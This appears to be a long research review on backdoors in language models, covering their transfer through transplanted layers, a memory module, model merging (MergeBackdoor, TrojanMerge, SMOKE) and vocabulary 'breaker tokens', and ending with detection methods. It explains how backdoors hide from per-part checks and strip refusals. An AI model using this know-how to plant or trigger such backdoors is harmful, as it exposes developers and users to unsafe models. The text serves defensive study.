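Replacement modules can hold a backdoor in a language model. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that the feed-forward modules in early layers, together with the initial embeddings, mattered most for the backdoors they studied. They could remove, insert and modify backdoors by replacing modules with simpler low-rank ones. They engineered these replacements for that purpose, so the experiment doesn't show what an ordinary layer carries over from a backdoored donor.

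### What transplanted layers carry in language models

Research on refusals gives a better idea of what ordinary layers carry. Like a backdoor, a refusal depends on what the input contains, although harmful requests are a much broader category than trigger phrases. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from two safety-trained models into matching models without safety training. They used only harmful prompts that the donor refused and the target answered before the weights were copied. The table shows how many of 30 prompts from each of three collections the target refused afterwards.

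| Donor | Weights moved | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | All feed-forward | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | All attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | All feed-forward | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The feed-forward weights carried far more refusal than the attention weights in every case. Liu and colleagues had also found that a backdoor in an adapter depended mostly on its feed-forward part. Parameter count may explain some of the difference, since the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, the target for the second donor, have about four times as many parameters as its attention matrices.

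Transplanting layers for one trait can also transfer a related, unwanted one. In a larger test with the RealSafe donor, the target refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts after receiving the feed-forward weights, but it also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts selected in the same way. After receiving the attention weights, it refused 8 of the harmful prompts and 2 of the harmless ones.

Zong and colleagues then moved the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers. In the larger test, the best single block, layers 8–11, carried over 13 of the 100 refusals. They then added the most helpful remaining block at each step, and the count rose to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64 before falling to 61 with the last block. They conclude that the blocks interact, because adding one lowered the number of refusals at some point in five of their six smaller series. But the declines were often small, and some decline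 at the end is expected because choosing the best block at each step favours combinations that scored well by chance.

Small transplants from the other donor carried over even less. Transplanting any single block produced at most 2 refusals out of 30, while transplanting all the blocks together produced up to 21. Each block may push the model towards refusing, but not enough to change the answer on its own. A backdoor spread over many layers could therefore seem absent from every small transplant and still appear in a large one.

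Whole layers can also carry skills. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, studied six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set had a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained to reason. The researchers looked for the run of neighbouring layers whose internal signals had changed most in relation to the rest of the model during reasoning training. They copied that run, 15–35% of the layers, into the instruction model without further training.

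Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on MATH-87, the set of mathematics problems they had used to find the layers, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two harder sets from the AIME competition. Two of the six models did slightly worse on one of the AIME sets. The location of the graft mattered a great deal:

| Share of problems solved after grafting | Selected layers | Equally many layers elsewhere |
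|---|---|---|
| Problems the target had solved before | 91.9% | 82.2% |
| Problems the target had not solved before | 18.1% | 10.0% |

The grafts placed elsewhere came from the same donor and had the same width as the selected grafts, so they are good controls for the disturbance that any replacement causes. In each of the six models, they broke more solutions than they fixed on average. Grafts placed where the weights had changed most did worse than the selected grafts in all 18 comparisons, so the size of the weight changes was a poor guide to location. An inspector who checks only the layers with the largest changes could likewise miss the layers that carry a hidden behaviour.

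The targets became only partly like their donors. On a scale from 0 (the original target) to 1 (the donor), based on the models' own solutions, two of the grafted models scored 0.3–0.7 and the other four scored less than 0.4. The grafted models also rarely repeated mistakes that the donor made and the original target didn't. This suggests that a general skill can transfer without the donor's particular answers, although a deliberately trained backdoor is likely to be stronger than an accidental mistake.

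Lee and colleagues also tried a medical model. Copying six of its layers into the instruction model it came from raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. But replacing those six layers in the medical model with the instruction model's did not lower its accuracy, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%. The layers could improve another model's medical accuracy even though the medical model didn't need them to maintain its own. The same could be true of a backdoor, so if a donor's backdoor still works after some of its layers are replaced, those layers may still be unsafe to transplant.

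### Similar signals are needed but are not enough

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, examined when a model still works after a transplant. Han compared the donor's and target's signals at the boundary using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For the same set of texts, CKA measures how closely the two models match in which texts they represent as similar. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

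The experiment used 135 grafts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers. The donors were copies of the target in which Han had disturbed some layers to varying degrees, giving CKA scores from 0.31 to 1.00. Han counted a graft as successful if it less than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. 64% of the grafts succeeded. In a random pair of one successful and one failed graft, the successful one had the higher CKA score about 79% of the time.

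Grafts with low CKA scores almost always failed, but some with high scores failed too. Near the output, for example at layers 20–21, grafts failed even at a CKA of about 1.00. Han attributes this to the last layers turning small mismatches into large changes in the output.

CKA also can't detect differences in the order in which two models store their signals. The donor and target in this section's opening example would score a perfect 1, even though the transplanted layer receives its input in the wrong order. In another experiment, Han reset some of a model's middle layers and retrained the model until its CKA with the original was about 0.99, but its perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse.

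Han's donors were all altered copies of the target, which is a much easier case than two models with different training histories. The success criterion is also based on ordinary text, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor survives the graft. Even a failed graft could keep one, though few people would use the resulting model.

Transplants into the last layers also worked poorly in other experiments. When Lee and colleagues replaced the final eight layers of the medical model with layers from a reasoning model, medical accuracy fell sharply and the model often repeated itself. Al-Zuraiqi (2026), in *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)*, trained three middle layers on new text, saved them as a separate file and inserted them at different depths. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, perplexity was 3.50 when they were inserted near the input and 9.58 near the output. Some other reported perplexities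 are as low as 1.00, which would mean near-perfect prediction of every word, so the ranking of positions is more trustworthy than the values.

The two studies differ on the early layers, where Al-Zuraiqi's transplants worked best but those in the medical model reduced accuracy. Al-Zuraiqi trained the donor layers to work directly on the target's embeddings, then inserted them and trained them again together with the adjacent layers. This retraining could compensate for a poor match between the donor layers and the target. It might also weaken any backdoor in the donor layers, because it would act as clean fine-tuning.

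The method lets people share layers as files, as they do adapters. Each file holds three layers, or 14–18% of a model, and the user doesn't need the data that trained them. Before inserting the layers, the software checks that the donor's dimensions and architecture fit the target, but a backdoored file made for the same architecture would pass this check.

### BadEngram and the memory component

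Some recent language models have a separate memory, which makes an obvious part to replace. DeepSeek's Engram design stores rows of numbers in large tables. Each short sequence of words or word fragments in the input leads to particular rows, so a given phrase always retrieves the same ones. A further set of weights, the fusion weights, converts the retrieved rows into a value and computes a gate between 0 and 1. Leaving out a smoothing step,

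new signal = old signal + gate × value

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, planted backdoors by changing only this memory. The rest of the model, which they call the backbone, kept its original weights. A fixed phrase is a convenient trigger because the memory already looks up short phrases.

The first test used a model of 14.2 million parameters that sorts sequences into five classes. The attack changed 72 table rows and the fusion weights. It succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs and was activated by 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 99.6%. Changing the fusion weights alone gave 90.3% success.

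To find out how the backdoor worked, the researchers altered one thing at a time while leaving the trigger in the input.

| Change to the backdoored model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 96.6% |
| Look up rows as if the trigger were absent | 0.13% |
| Return the original values of the rows | 0.15% |
| Close the gates at the trigger | 0.32% |
| Keep the changed table, restore the fusion weights | 0.85% |
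| Keep the changed fusion weights, restore the table | 0.10% |

The first three changes show that the trigger acts through the memory, since the backbone still receives the trigger but does not respond to it. Further tests showed that the gate does not detect the trigger. The attack still succeeded 95.1% of the time with the original gates and altered values, compared with 8.9% with the altered gates and original values. The original gates were already open enough to let the attacker's values through.

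The last two rows of the results table are the most relevant to transplants. The altered memory table and fusion weights had adapted to each other during training, and the backdoor failed when either was paired with the original version of the other. Moving only the memory table into a clean model would therefore not have transferred this backdoor. Transplanting a single part is not safe in general, though, because the researchers also trained fusion weights whose backdoor worked with the original memory table.

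The researchers also put all the memory outputs of the backdoored model into the clean one, and success was again exactly 96.6%. The two models had identical backbones, so the combination had to behave like the backdoored model. Fogel and colleagues rightly treat the result mainly as a check that their changes had stayed within the memory.

They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a public 176-billion-parameter model with a similar memory, released in August 2026. They changed only its fusion weights, 0.019% of the total, to make the model comply with harmful requests. The tests used 115 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, all with added wording meant to get past refusals. They trained a separate version for each set of requests and did not count answers that agreed to help but contained nothing useful.

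| Model and input | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The rates are lower than in the small model, where the attack only had to change one of five labels. There is still little doubt that the effect comes from combining the trigger with the altered weights, since neither had much effect alone. A second trigger gave a rate of 67.0% on HarmBench, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual phrase.

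In this model the memory weights are in the same files as the other weights, but the Engram design also allows people to distribute the memory separately. A supplier could then replace the memory without changing the backbone, so checking the backbone would not reveal the replacement. A later section covers the integrity check that Fogel and colleagues propose.

The researchers also attached an Engram memory to DeepSeek-llm-7b-chat, an older model without one. With the backdoored memory, the model complied with 79.5% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 23.9% of those that didn't. Without the memory, it complied with 27.3% whether or not the trigger was present, so it already complied with many harmful requests before the graft. This graft is closer to an adapter than to a transplant, because the researchers trained the new memory inside the target model specifically to create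 the backdoor. They did not report a clean control with the same memory trained on something harmless.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that copies ordinary layers from a backdoored language model into a clean one and then tests the trigger. The nearest precedent may be the BadNets traffic sign detector, but that was a small image model, and the researchers retrained its later layers from scratch.

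The results with refusals and reasoning suggest that a backdoor would often carry over in part, and more fully if the transplant includes both the layers that detect the trigger and those that produce the response to it. To test this, an investigator could fine-tune three models from one base: a backdoored donor, a clean donor trained the same way except for the backdoor, and a target trained for another purpose. A harmless behaviour, such as ending an answer with a fixed sentence, would be enough for a first test.

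The main graft needs several comparisons. Some are sham controls (named after sham surgery), in which the investigator follows the same procedure but leaves out the element being tested.

| Graft | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Backdoored donor's layers into the target | Whether the trigger now works |
| Clean donor's layers into the target | What any similar donor would cause |
| Target's own layers, copied out and back | Whether the copying itself changes the model |
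| Target's own layers with random changes as large as the donor's | Whether disruption alone could explain the result |
| Clean donor's layers into the backdoored donor | Whether the backdoor needs those layers |

If b₁ and b₀ are the rates of the behaviour with and without the trigger after the backdoored graft, and c₁ and c₀ are the same rates after the clean one, then

effect of the backdoored layers = (b₁ − b₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

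Suppose the rates are 48% and 6% after the backdoored graft, and 9% and 5% after the clean one. The differences are 42 and 4 percentage points, so the backdoored layers account for 38 points.

The investigator would repeat this for different depths and numbers of layers, and for attention and feed-forward weights separately. Each transplant also needs a test of ordinary performance, because one that ruins the model is weak evidence of what would happen in practice. Showing that nothing carried over takes many prompts. If the trigger fails 100 times out of 100, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and 1,000 failures out of 1,000 would lower that limit to about 0.3%.

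Signs of the donor in the target's internal signals would not be enough to show that a hidden behaviour had transferred. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) distinguish between donor traits that can be detected, those that can be transplanted, and those that go on influencing the model that receives them. They trained five small networks to read handwritten digits and, after aligning the networks' signals, could identify the donor in all 20 pairings. They transplanted nothing, so their result concerns only detection. Testing a backdoor's trigger right after the graft would show whether the backdoor can be transplanted, and testing it again after further clean training would show whether the backdoor lasts.

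The same grafts could then go into less closely related targets, first one with much more training since the shared base and then one with a different base. The target with a different base would probably need a trained adapter to translate signals between it and the graft. The clean control would need an adapter trained the same way, since the adapter itself could weaken the backdoor or change how often the target misbehaves.

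## Parts that are harmless alone and harmful once combined

Hubs that scan uploads examine each file separately, and careful developers test each donor before merging it. Both assume that a combination is safe if every part passes inspection. This assumption holds reasonably well for most of the backdoors described so far, because the donor already responds to its trigger before the move. It fails for a smaller group of attacks in which no part misbehaves until a developer combines them.

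### Why the claim fails

Suppose a model answers a harmful request whenever an internal score exceeds 5, and the score starts at 0. Two adapters each raise it by 3. The model refuses with either adapter alone, because the score is only 3, but answers with both attached, because the score reaches 6. Someone who only tests the adapters separately will therefore never see the harmful answer.

This example adds the two changes at full strength, as a user does by attaching both adapters. Averaging would halve each change and bring the total back to 3, and an average of two numbers below 5 is always below 5. But averaging can also produce an answer that neither donor gives, provided there are more than two possible answers. Here are two donors' scores for a picture of a speed limit sign with an attacker's patch on it:

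| Model | Speed limit | Give way | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First donor | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Second donor | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Average of the two | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Neither donor model labels the picture "stop", but their average does. The second donor mislabels the picture, but nobody would have tested it on road signs if its maker had advertised it for satellite images.

A hub cannot solve this problem by testing the combinations in advance, because only the developer knows which one to test. A thousand donors with a common base can form 499,500 pairs, and each pair can be combined using any number of different coefficients.

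Four published attacks exploit the gap, and they differ most in how much the attacker has to control.

| Attack | What the attacker prepares | What it is combined with | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MergeBackdoor | Two or more donors | Each other, and possibly clean donors | Yes |
| TrojanMerge | Both donors in a merge of two | Each other | No |
| SMOKE | One donor | Ordinary donors with the same base | Yes |
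| Breaker token | One vocabulary entry in a donor | A target from another model family | No |

### Several prepared donors

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MergeBackdoor, the attack that requires the most from the attacker. The attacker trains several donors jointly so that each one ignores the trigger when used alone, but the merged model responds to it. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues compare this effect to dropping mints into cola, and earlier attacks on merging to pouring sewage into beer.

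They tested the attack on image classifiers, on text classifiers built from BERT (an older language model), and on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral. The twelve datasets came in pairs, and one merge joined a classifier of satellite images with a classifier of traffic signs. The attack succeeded no more often than random guessing before merging, and nearly 100% of the time afterward. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was comparable to that of normally trained models both before and after merging.

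A rise to nearly 100% is more impressive on datasets with more classes. Random guessing gives the attacker's answer about 10% of the time with ten classes, but 50% of the time when a model only has to label film reviews as positive or negative.

The backdoor survived simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. It also survived when the researchers added clean donors to a prepared pair. The attack success rate stayed high at every merge setting where the merged model still performed normally, so a developer could not easily remove the backdoor by changing the settings. All twelve datasets involve classification, so the experiments don't show whether the method could hide a broader change, such as a loss of refusals.

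The attack's main weakness is that a developer has to choose at least two of the attacker's donors. If 1% of developers pick the first donor and 1% independently pick the second, only one developer in 10,000 merges both. The attacker can improve these odds by publishing the donors as a matching set. The prepared parts for the chat models were adapters, which people often publish in sets.

### A harmful change split between two models

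TrojanMerge also needs two prepared donors, but it has no trigger. The merged model answers harmful requests from anyone, so this is a hidden loss of safety rather than a backdoor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on three model families in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*. For each family, they altered part of the feed-forward weights in two safety-trained models and then merged them. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model answered.

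| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First donor, original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| First donor, prepared | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second donor, original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Second donor, prepared | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Merge of the originals (clean control) | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Merge of the prepared donors | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The clean control rules out merging itself as the cause. A little arithmetic explains how an average can be more harmful than either of its parts. Let H be a change to the weights that removes refusals, and let Z be another change that masks its effect. One donor contains H + Z and the other contains H − Z. An equal average is

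½(H + Z) + ½(H − Z) = H

so the masks cancel and the harmful change remains at full strength. If the first donor has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the result is H + 0.8Z, and most of the mask is still there. The experiments fit this account. The merged Mistral model answered 84.8% of harmful requests at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but 46.9% at 0.9 and 0.1.

The donors are less harmless than the attack's description suggests. Three of the six prepared donors answered harmful requests at a rate over 20 percentage points higher than the originals did. The prepared donors also scored 5 to 16 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The largest drop, from 64.1% to 48.1%, was in one of the Mistral models. Li and colleagues describe both kinds of damage as minor, but a developer who compared a donor with the model it is supposed to improve would probably notice the damage.

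The attack also depends on the developer's choices. The combined update had little effect when scaled to 0.4 or less, and the merged Llama 3 model then answered at most 20% of the requests. Where the merge settings were open, the researchers chose the ones that caused the most harm, so the table shows close to the best case for the attacker. The researchers report no merge of a prepared donor with an ordinary one, which is what a developer would get by choosing only one of the pair.

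Li and colleagues also tried a merging method that uses safety data to choose the weights. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two donors. They count this as a failure of the defence, because the developer doesn't get a balanced merge. But a model made almost entirely from one donor should behave much like that donor alone, so the method may still have prevented the attack.

TrojanMerge is easy to discover after the merge because it has no trigger. If a model answers 72% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses ten in a row is about three in a million. The attack works only on developers who test the donor models but not the merged model.

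### One prepared donor among ordinary ones

SMOKE is harder to avoid because it needs only one prepared donor. Chen and colleagues built this donor, the supposed safety specialist, to respond to its trigger only after a merge. They trained it against the simulated merges most likely to suppress the backdoor.

They merged donors from three model families with public models specialised in areas such as programming and languages. These are the shares of 120 harmful requests answered after task arithmetic with one ordinary model:

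| Model family | Prepared donor alone, trigger | Merge, no trigger | Merge, trigger | Merge without the prepared donor, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 10.8% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2.5% | 86.7% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |

The rate with the trigger stayed between 85.8% and 95.8% when the merge used TIES or DARE, or included a second ordinary model. These figures count any answer without a refusal phrase. When a language model judged whether the answers were harmful, the rates were 71.7–85.8%.

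The last column is a slightly imperfect control. Chen and colleagues replaced the prepared donor with the unmodified base model, whose update is zero, so in effect they merged without a donor. A safety specialist trained without tampering would have been a better comparison. Still, the same merged model behaved very differently with and without the trigger, which an ordinary side effect of merging would not explain.

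As advertised, adding the donor to a merge of Llama models raised the safety score on requests without the trigger, from 73.8% to 83.3%, though the programming score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%. A developer who tested the merged model with ordinary harmful requests might conclude that the donor had made it safer. Backdoor detectors found nothing in the donor but did flag the merged model, so a developer would need to run them again after the merge.

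Dilution defeats SMOKE, as it does other backdoors. When Chen and colleagues averaged Qwen models equally, the attack success rate fell sharply between three and four models:

| Models in the average | Coefficient of each | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0% |

At full strength, with each model at a coefficient of 1, the number of models had the opposite effect. With five models, the merged model answered none of the harmful requests without the trigger and 95% of those with it. With seven, it answered 92.5% without the trigger, although each of the seven had answered fewer than 5% alone. The researchers attribute this increase to interference between the updates. One of the seven was the prepared donor, and they report no seven-model merge without it, so how much it contributed is unclear. But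 if interference is the cause, the claim about safe parts can fail without any attacker.

### A donor just inside the boundary

Chen and colleagues also prove that a donor of this kind can exist. Each possible setting of a model's weights can be pictured as a point on a map. The model refuses harmful requests that contain the trigger at some points and answers them at others, with a boundary between the two regions. Merging moves the model from the donor's point to a new one. A donor just inside the safe region passes every refusal test, but merging can move it across the boundary.

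To use the earlier example, the prepared donor brings the score to 4.9 and an ordinary model adds 0.3. The total of 5.2 is over the threshold of 5, although the ordinary model's maker did nothing wrong.

The proof assumes that the model's safety changes smoothly as its weights change, and that some settings of the weights are unsafe. It also assumes that, at some point on the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, at least one of the shifts that merging could cause points into the unsafe region. The attacker can then place the donor just on the safe side of that point.

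The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, because if an outward shift exists, it is not surprising that a donor can sit where the shift pushes it over the boundary. The slope at the boundary also guarantees only that a short enough step ends in the unsafe region. A longer step could cross a narrow unsafe strip and end in a safe region on the other side. The theorem also covers only requests with the trigger, so it would hold even for a merged model that had lost its safety completely and answered requests with or without the trigger.

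The theorem gives no probability that a developer's merge points outwards, or that a model ends up near the boundary by accident, so it does not show how often ordinary merges activate anything. Chen and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to put a model near the boundary, and two of their experiments support this. When they prepared a Llama donor against random shifts instead of the most difficult ones, the attack succeeded at most 12.5% of the time after merging. When they took an existing attack on merging and tried to hide it with safety training, it succeeded at most 47% of the time after merging, and on two of the three model families the donor still responded to the trigger 35–48% of the time when tested alone.

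A second part of the theorem proves a weaker version of the original claim. If a donor is further from the boundary than the largest shift a merge can cause, the merged model stays in the safe region. A donor therefore needs a safety margin as well as a good test result. Nobody has a practical way to measure that margin in a model with billions of weights, and a donor that refuses 120 requests out of 120 could have a wide margin or a narrow one.

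### One added vocabulary entry

The first three attacks need donors that share a base. Breaker tokens work between unrelated models, and they exploit the transplanting of vocabularies.

In such a transplant, the target needs new embedding rows for the tokens that only the donor has. Copying the donor's rows would not help, because the same numbers mean different things in the two models and the rows may differ in length. Common transplant tools instead rely on the tokens that both models have, which are usually numerous. A tool first approximates the donor's row for a new token as a weighted combination of the donor's rows for shared tokens. It then applies the same weights, or coefficients, to the target's rows for those shared tokens. If the donor's row for "kitten" is roughly 0.7 times "cat" plus 0.4 times "baby", the target gets 0.7 times its own "cat" plus 0.4 times its own "baby".

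This works when the shared tokens relate to each other similarly in both models. Otherwise, the same coefficients can give very different results. Suppose two shared tokens, P and Q, have almost identical rows in the donor but different ones in the target, and the new token is 4 × P − 4 × Q. To choose its next token, a model scores each token by multiplying the numbers in its internal state by the matching numbers in the token's row and adding up the products. Let the state be (1, 0) in both models.

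| | Donor | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Row for P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Row for Q | (1, 0.1) | (0, 1) |
| New row, 4 × P − 4 × Q | (0, −0.4) | (4, −4) |
| Score of P | 1 | 1 |
| Score of Q | 1 | 0 |
| Score of the new token | 0 | 4 |

In the donor, P and Q nearly cancel and the new token scores lower than both, but in the target they don't cancel and it scores higher than both. If the target model is often in a state like this, it will keep outputting the token.

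Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, used this mismatch to build what they call breaker tokens. The attacker adds only one token and its row to a donor. The attacker needs to know which target a developer will use and how the transplant tool works, but both are often public. The attacker also chooses the token's text, which can be an insult, a hidden tag that identifies the model's output, or a string that makes the output useless when repeated.

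The researchers tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models with up to 3 billion parameters. They measured the share of answers containing the token on three sets of 256 ordinary prompts. In 10 of the 20 pairs, the token appeared in at least 50% of the target's answers on one of the sets, but in no more than 5% of the donor's answers on any set. In four pairs, including both pairings of the two Qwen models, the token almost never appeared in the target's answers either. Adding a token whose row contained random numbers had no effect in the two pairs where the researchers tried it.

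Many of these transplants damaged the target even without an attack. For example, a clean transplant from Gemma 2 raised the perplexity of a small Qwen model from 26 to 596, and nobody would deploy the result. In a larger set of 65 pairs, Liu and colleagues list six in which the clean transplant left the target usable and the attack made the breaker token appear in over 90% of answers on at least one prompt set. These six include only one of the ten successful small pairs. The attack can therefore work on models that people might use, but less often than the figure of 10 in 20 suggests.

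A single donor can be used against many targets. The researchers used one Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters against 13 targets from five families, adding a different row to it for each target. The average emission rate exceeded 99% in eight targets and exceeded 68% in ten, while the donor's rate never exceeded 3%. In another test, they added five such rows to one donor. The donor produced none of the tokens, but each of the five targets had at least one prompt set on which every answer contained at least one of them.

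The effect on the output varied by pair. In one pair, the target repeated the token and wrote nothing else. In another, the token appeared in 66% of answers but made up only 9% of the text, and the rest remained readable.

### What happens to a breaker token afterwards

Developers often fine-tune or merge a model after changing its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on two Qwen models that had received a breaker token from a Ministral donor. Before fine-tuning, the token appeared in at least 98% of answers on every prompt set. Afterwards the emission rates depended on how closely the prompts resembled the training data:

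| Target | Adapter trained on | Instructions | Mathematics | Continuing encyclopedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | General instructions | 3% | 70% | 99% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mathematics | 64% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | General instructions | 3% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics | 80% | 1% | 94% |

A developer who trained and tested the model on mathematics would think the problem had gone. Training on general instructions worked better, especially on the second model, but did little for text continuation. The adapters changed the attention and feed-forward matrices but not the vocabulary table, so the planted row did not change. Training all the weights might have been more effective. In *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, a plain-language account of the work, Liu, Yu and colleagues name retraining the embeddings as a possible defence that they had not tested.

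Merging did not help. The researchers merged two affected models with clean relatives, and the emission rate was between 99.6% and 100%. The clean relative has no row for the added token, so the merge copies the row from the affected model at full strength. Most backdoors weaken when their weights are averaged with clean ones, but here there is no clean row to average with. The researchers did average or replace the other weights, which could have disturbed the token's effect but didn't.

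### Whether a donor carries a behaviour it never shows

By the four measurements, these attacks belong in the row for behaviours that appear only after combination, although some of the TrojanMerge donors already misbehave more than they should. This classification describes only what a tester observes, so the behaviour may have been in the donor all along.

In SMOKE, the donor must already contain nearly everything the harmful behaviour needs, because Chen and colleagues brought the behaviour out in two ways without merging. They rounded a Llama donor's weights to a lower precision, which people routinely do to save memory, and it then answered 91.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 72.5% without it. They also briefly fine-tuned a Qwen donor on examples of safe behaviour, after which it answered 95.8% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. Fine-tuning a Llama donor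 on ordinary instructions did not have this effect. Since such different changes release the behaviour, the ordinary models in a merge must contribute little beyond disturbing the donor's weights. The same reasoning applies to misbehaviour that a user's own fine-tuning switches on.

TrojanMerge differs by mixing each donor's harmful change with a mask that only the other donor can remove. An investigator with a single donor sees only the sum of the harmful change (H) and the mask (Z) and cannot separate them, just as someone given the number 10 cannot tell whether it came from 6 + 4 or 3 + 7. The behaviour is therefore better attributed to the pair than to either donor. If one donor were merged with an unrelated model, the mask would not cancel, and the harmful change might never show.

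A breaker token contains even less of a behaviour on its own. In the donor, it is one row that corresponds to a set of coefficients, and their effect depends on the target's own table, so a row made for one target can fail in another. One breaker token appeared in up to 77% of answers from its intended target and up to 76% from a second model, while another's rate fell from 88% to 30%.

A developer deciding whom to blame will find the clean control more useful than inspecting the donor, because the control works whether or not the donor ever misbehaved alone. If there are two prepared donors, replacing either one may stop the behaviour, so a developer who tries only one swap could wrongly clear the other.

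### How realistic the threat is

None of the papers on these four attacks reports a case outside a laboratory. A token that keeps turning up in answers, or a model that answers most harmful requests, would soon draw complaints. But a merged model with a working trigger would look normal until somebody used the trigger, so the lack of reports is much weaker evidence that MergeBackdoor and SMOKE have not been used.

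The conditions for the attacks exist. Developers merge public models from strangers, and mergekit, a widely used merging program, includes a vocabulary transplant tool that accepts a donor's new tokens by default. According to Liu and colleagues, at least one published model, Arcee's SuperNova-Medius, was made with this kind of transplant. SMOKE took 52 to 100 minutes of training on four data-centre graphics processors, which is within reach of a small group.

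An ordinary backdoored adapter is a simpler option for an attacker, though. It works at full strength as soon as a user attaches it, needs no second part, and goes through few checks. Hiding a behaviour until the parts are combined helps the attacker only if someone inspects the parts closely enough to catch an ordinary backdoor. If hubs start to scan every upload thoroughly, attackers will have more reason to use backdoors that activate only when parts are combined, and a clean scan of each part will be weaker evidence that the merged model is safe.

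## How far an inherited backdoor can be detected

A hub needs to know whether an uploaded component is backdoored. A developer needs to know whether a merged model is backdoored, and the model's operator needs to know whether an incoming request contains a trigger. A method that works for one of these tasks may not work for the others. For example, a filter that recognises triggered requests is of little use to a hub, which has no triggered requests to test it on.

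Ordinary security software doesn't help with any of the three questions. Malware scanners search model files for code that runs when someone loads the model, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats backdoors as a separate and subtler problem.

Most backdoor detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad items flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean ones flagged. The AUROC, a common summary that needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

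### Reconstructing a trigger by search

A short, innocent phrase that makes a model misbehave on almost any input is strong evidence of a backdoor. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are 27 trillion possible three-token phrases, too many to try. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, build the phrase up one token at a time. For a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, their search for a trigger that makes reviews positive works as follows:

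1. Insert each token into negative reviews and measure how far it pushes the model towards "positive".
2. Exclude or mark down words such as "magnificent", which ought to make a review more positive.
3. Keep the 20 best tokens, extend each by one more token, and keep the 20 best results.
4. Stop at three tokens, repeat the search for "negative", and compare how many reviews the best phrases flip and how confidently.

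The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a small language model, five of them on poisoned reviews. The scores separated the poisoned models from the clean ones, and for some the search recovered the exact trigger. But the researchers did not set a threshold in advance, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate. The method also needs sample reviews of each class and a short list of possible answers, which a chat model doesn't have.

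*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search for a trigger in chat models by extracting some of the model's training data. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates continuations using 510 different sampling settings. It then collects fragments that recur in the outputs and places each one before a few ordinary questions.

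A fragment scores well if it has three effects that the researchers had seen with real triggers: the question's tokens draw little information from the fragment, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's normal answer. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten highest-scoring fragments substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because fragments often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words produced harmful answers. But Bullwinkel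 and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers.

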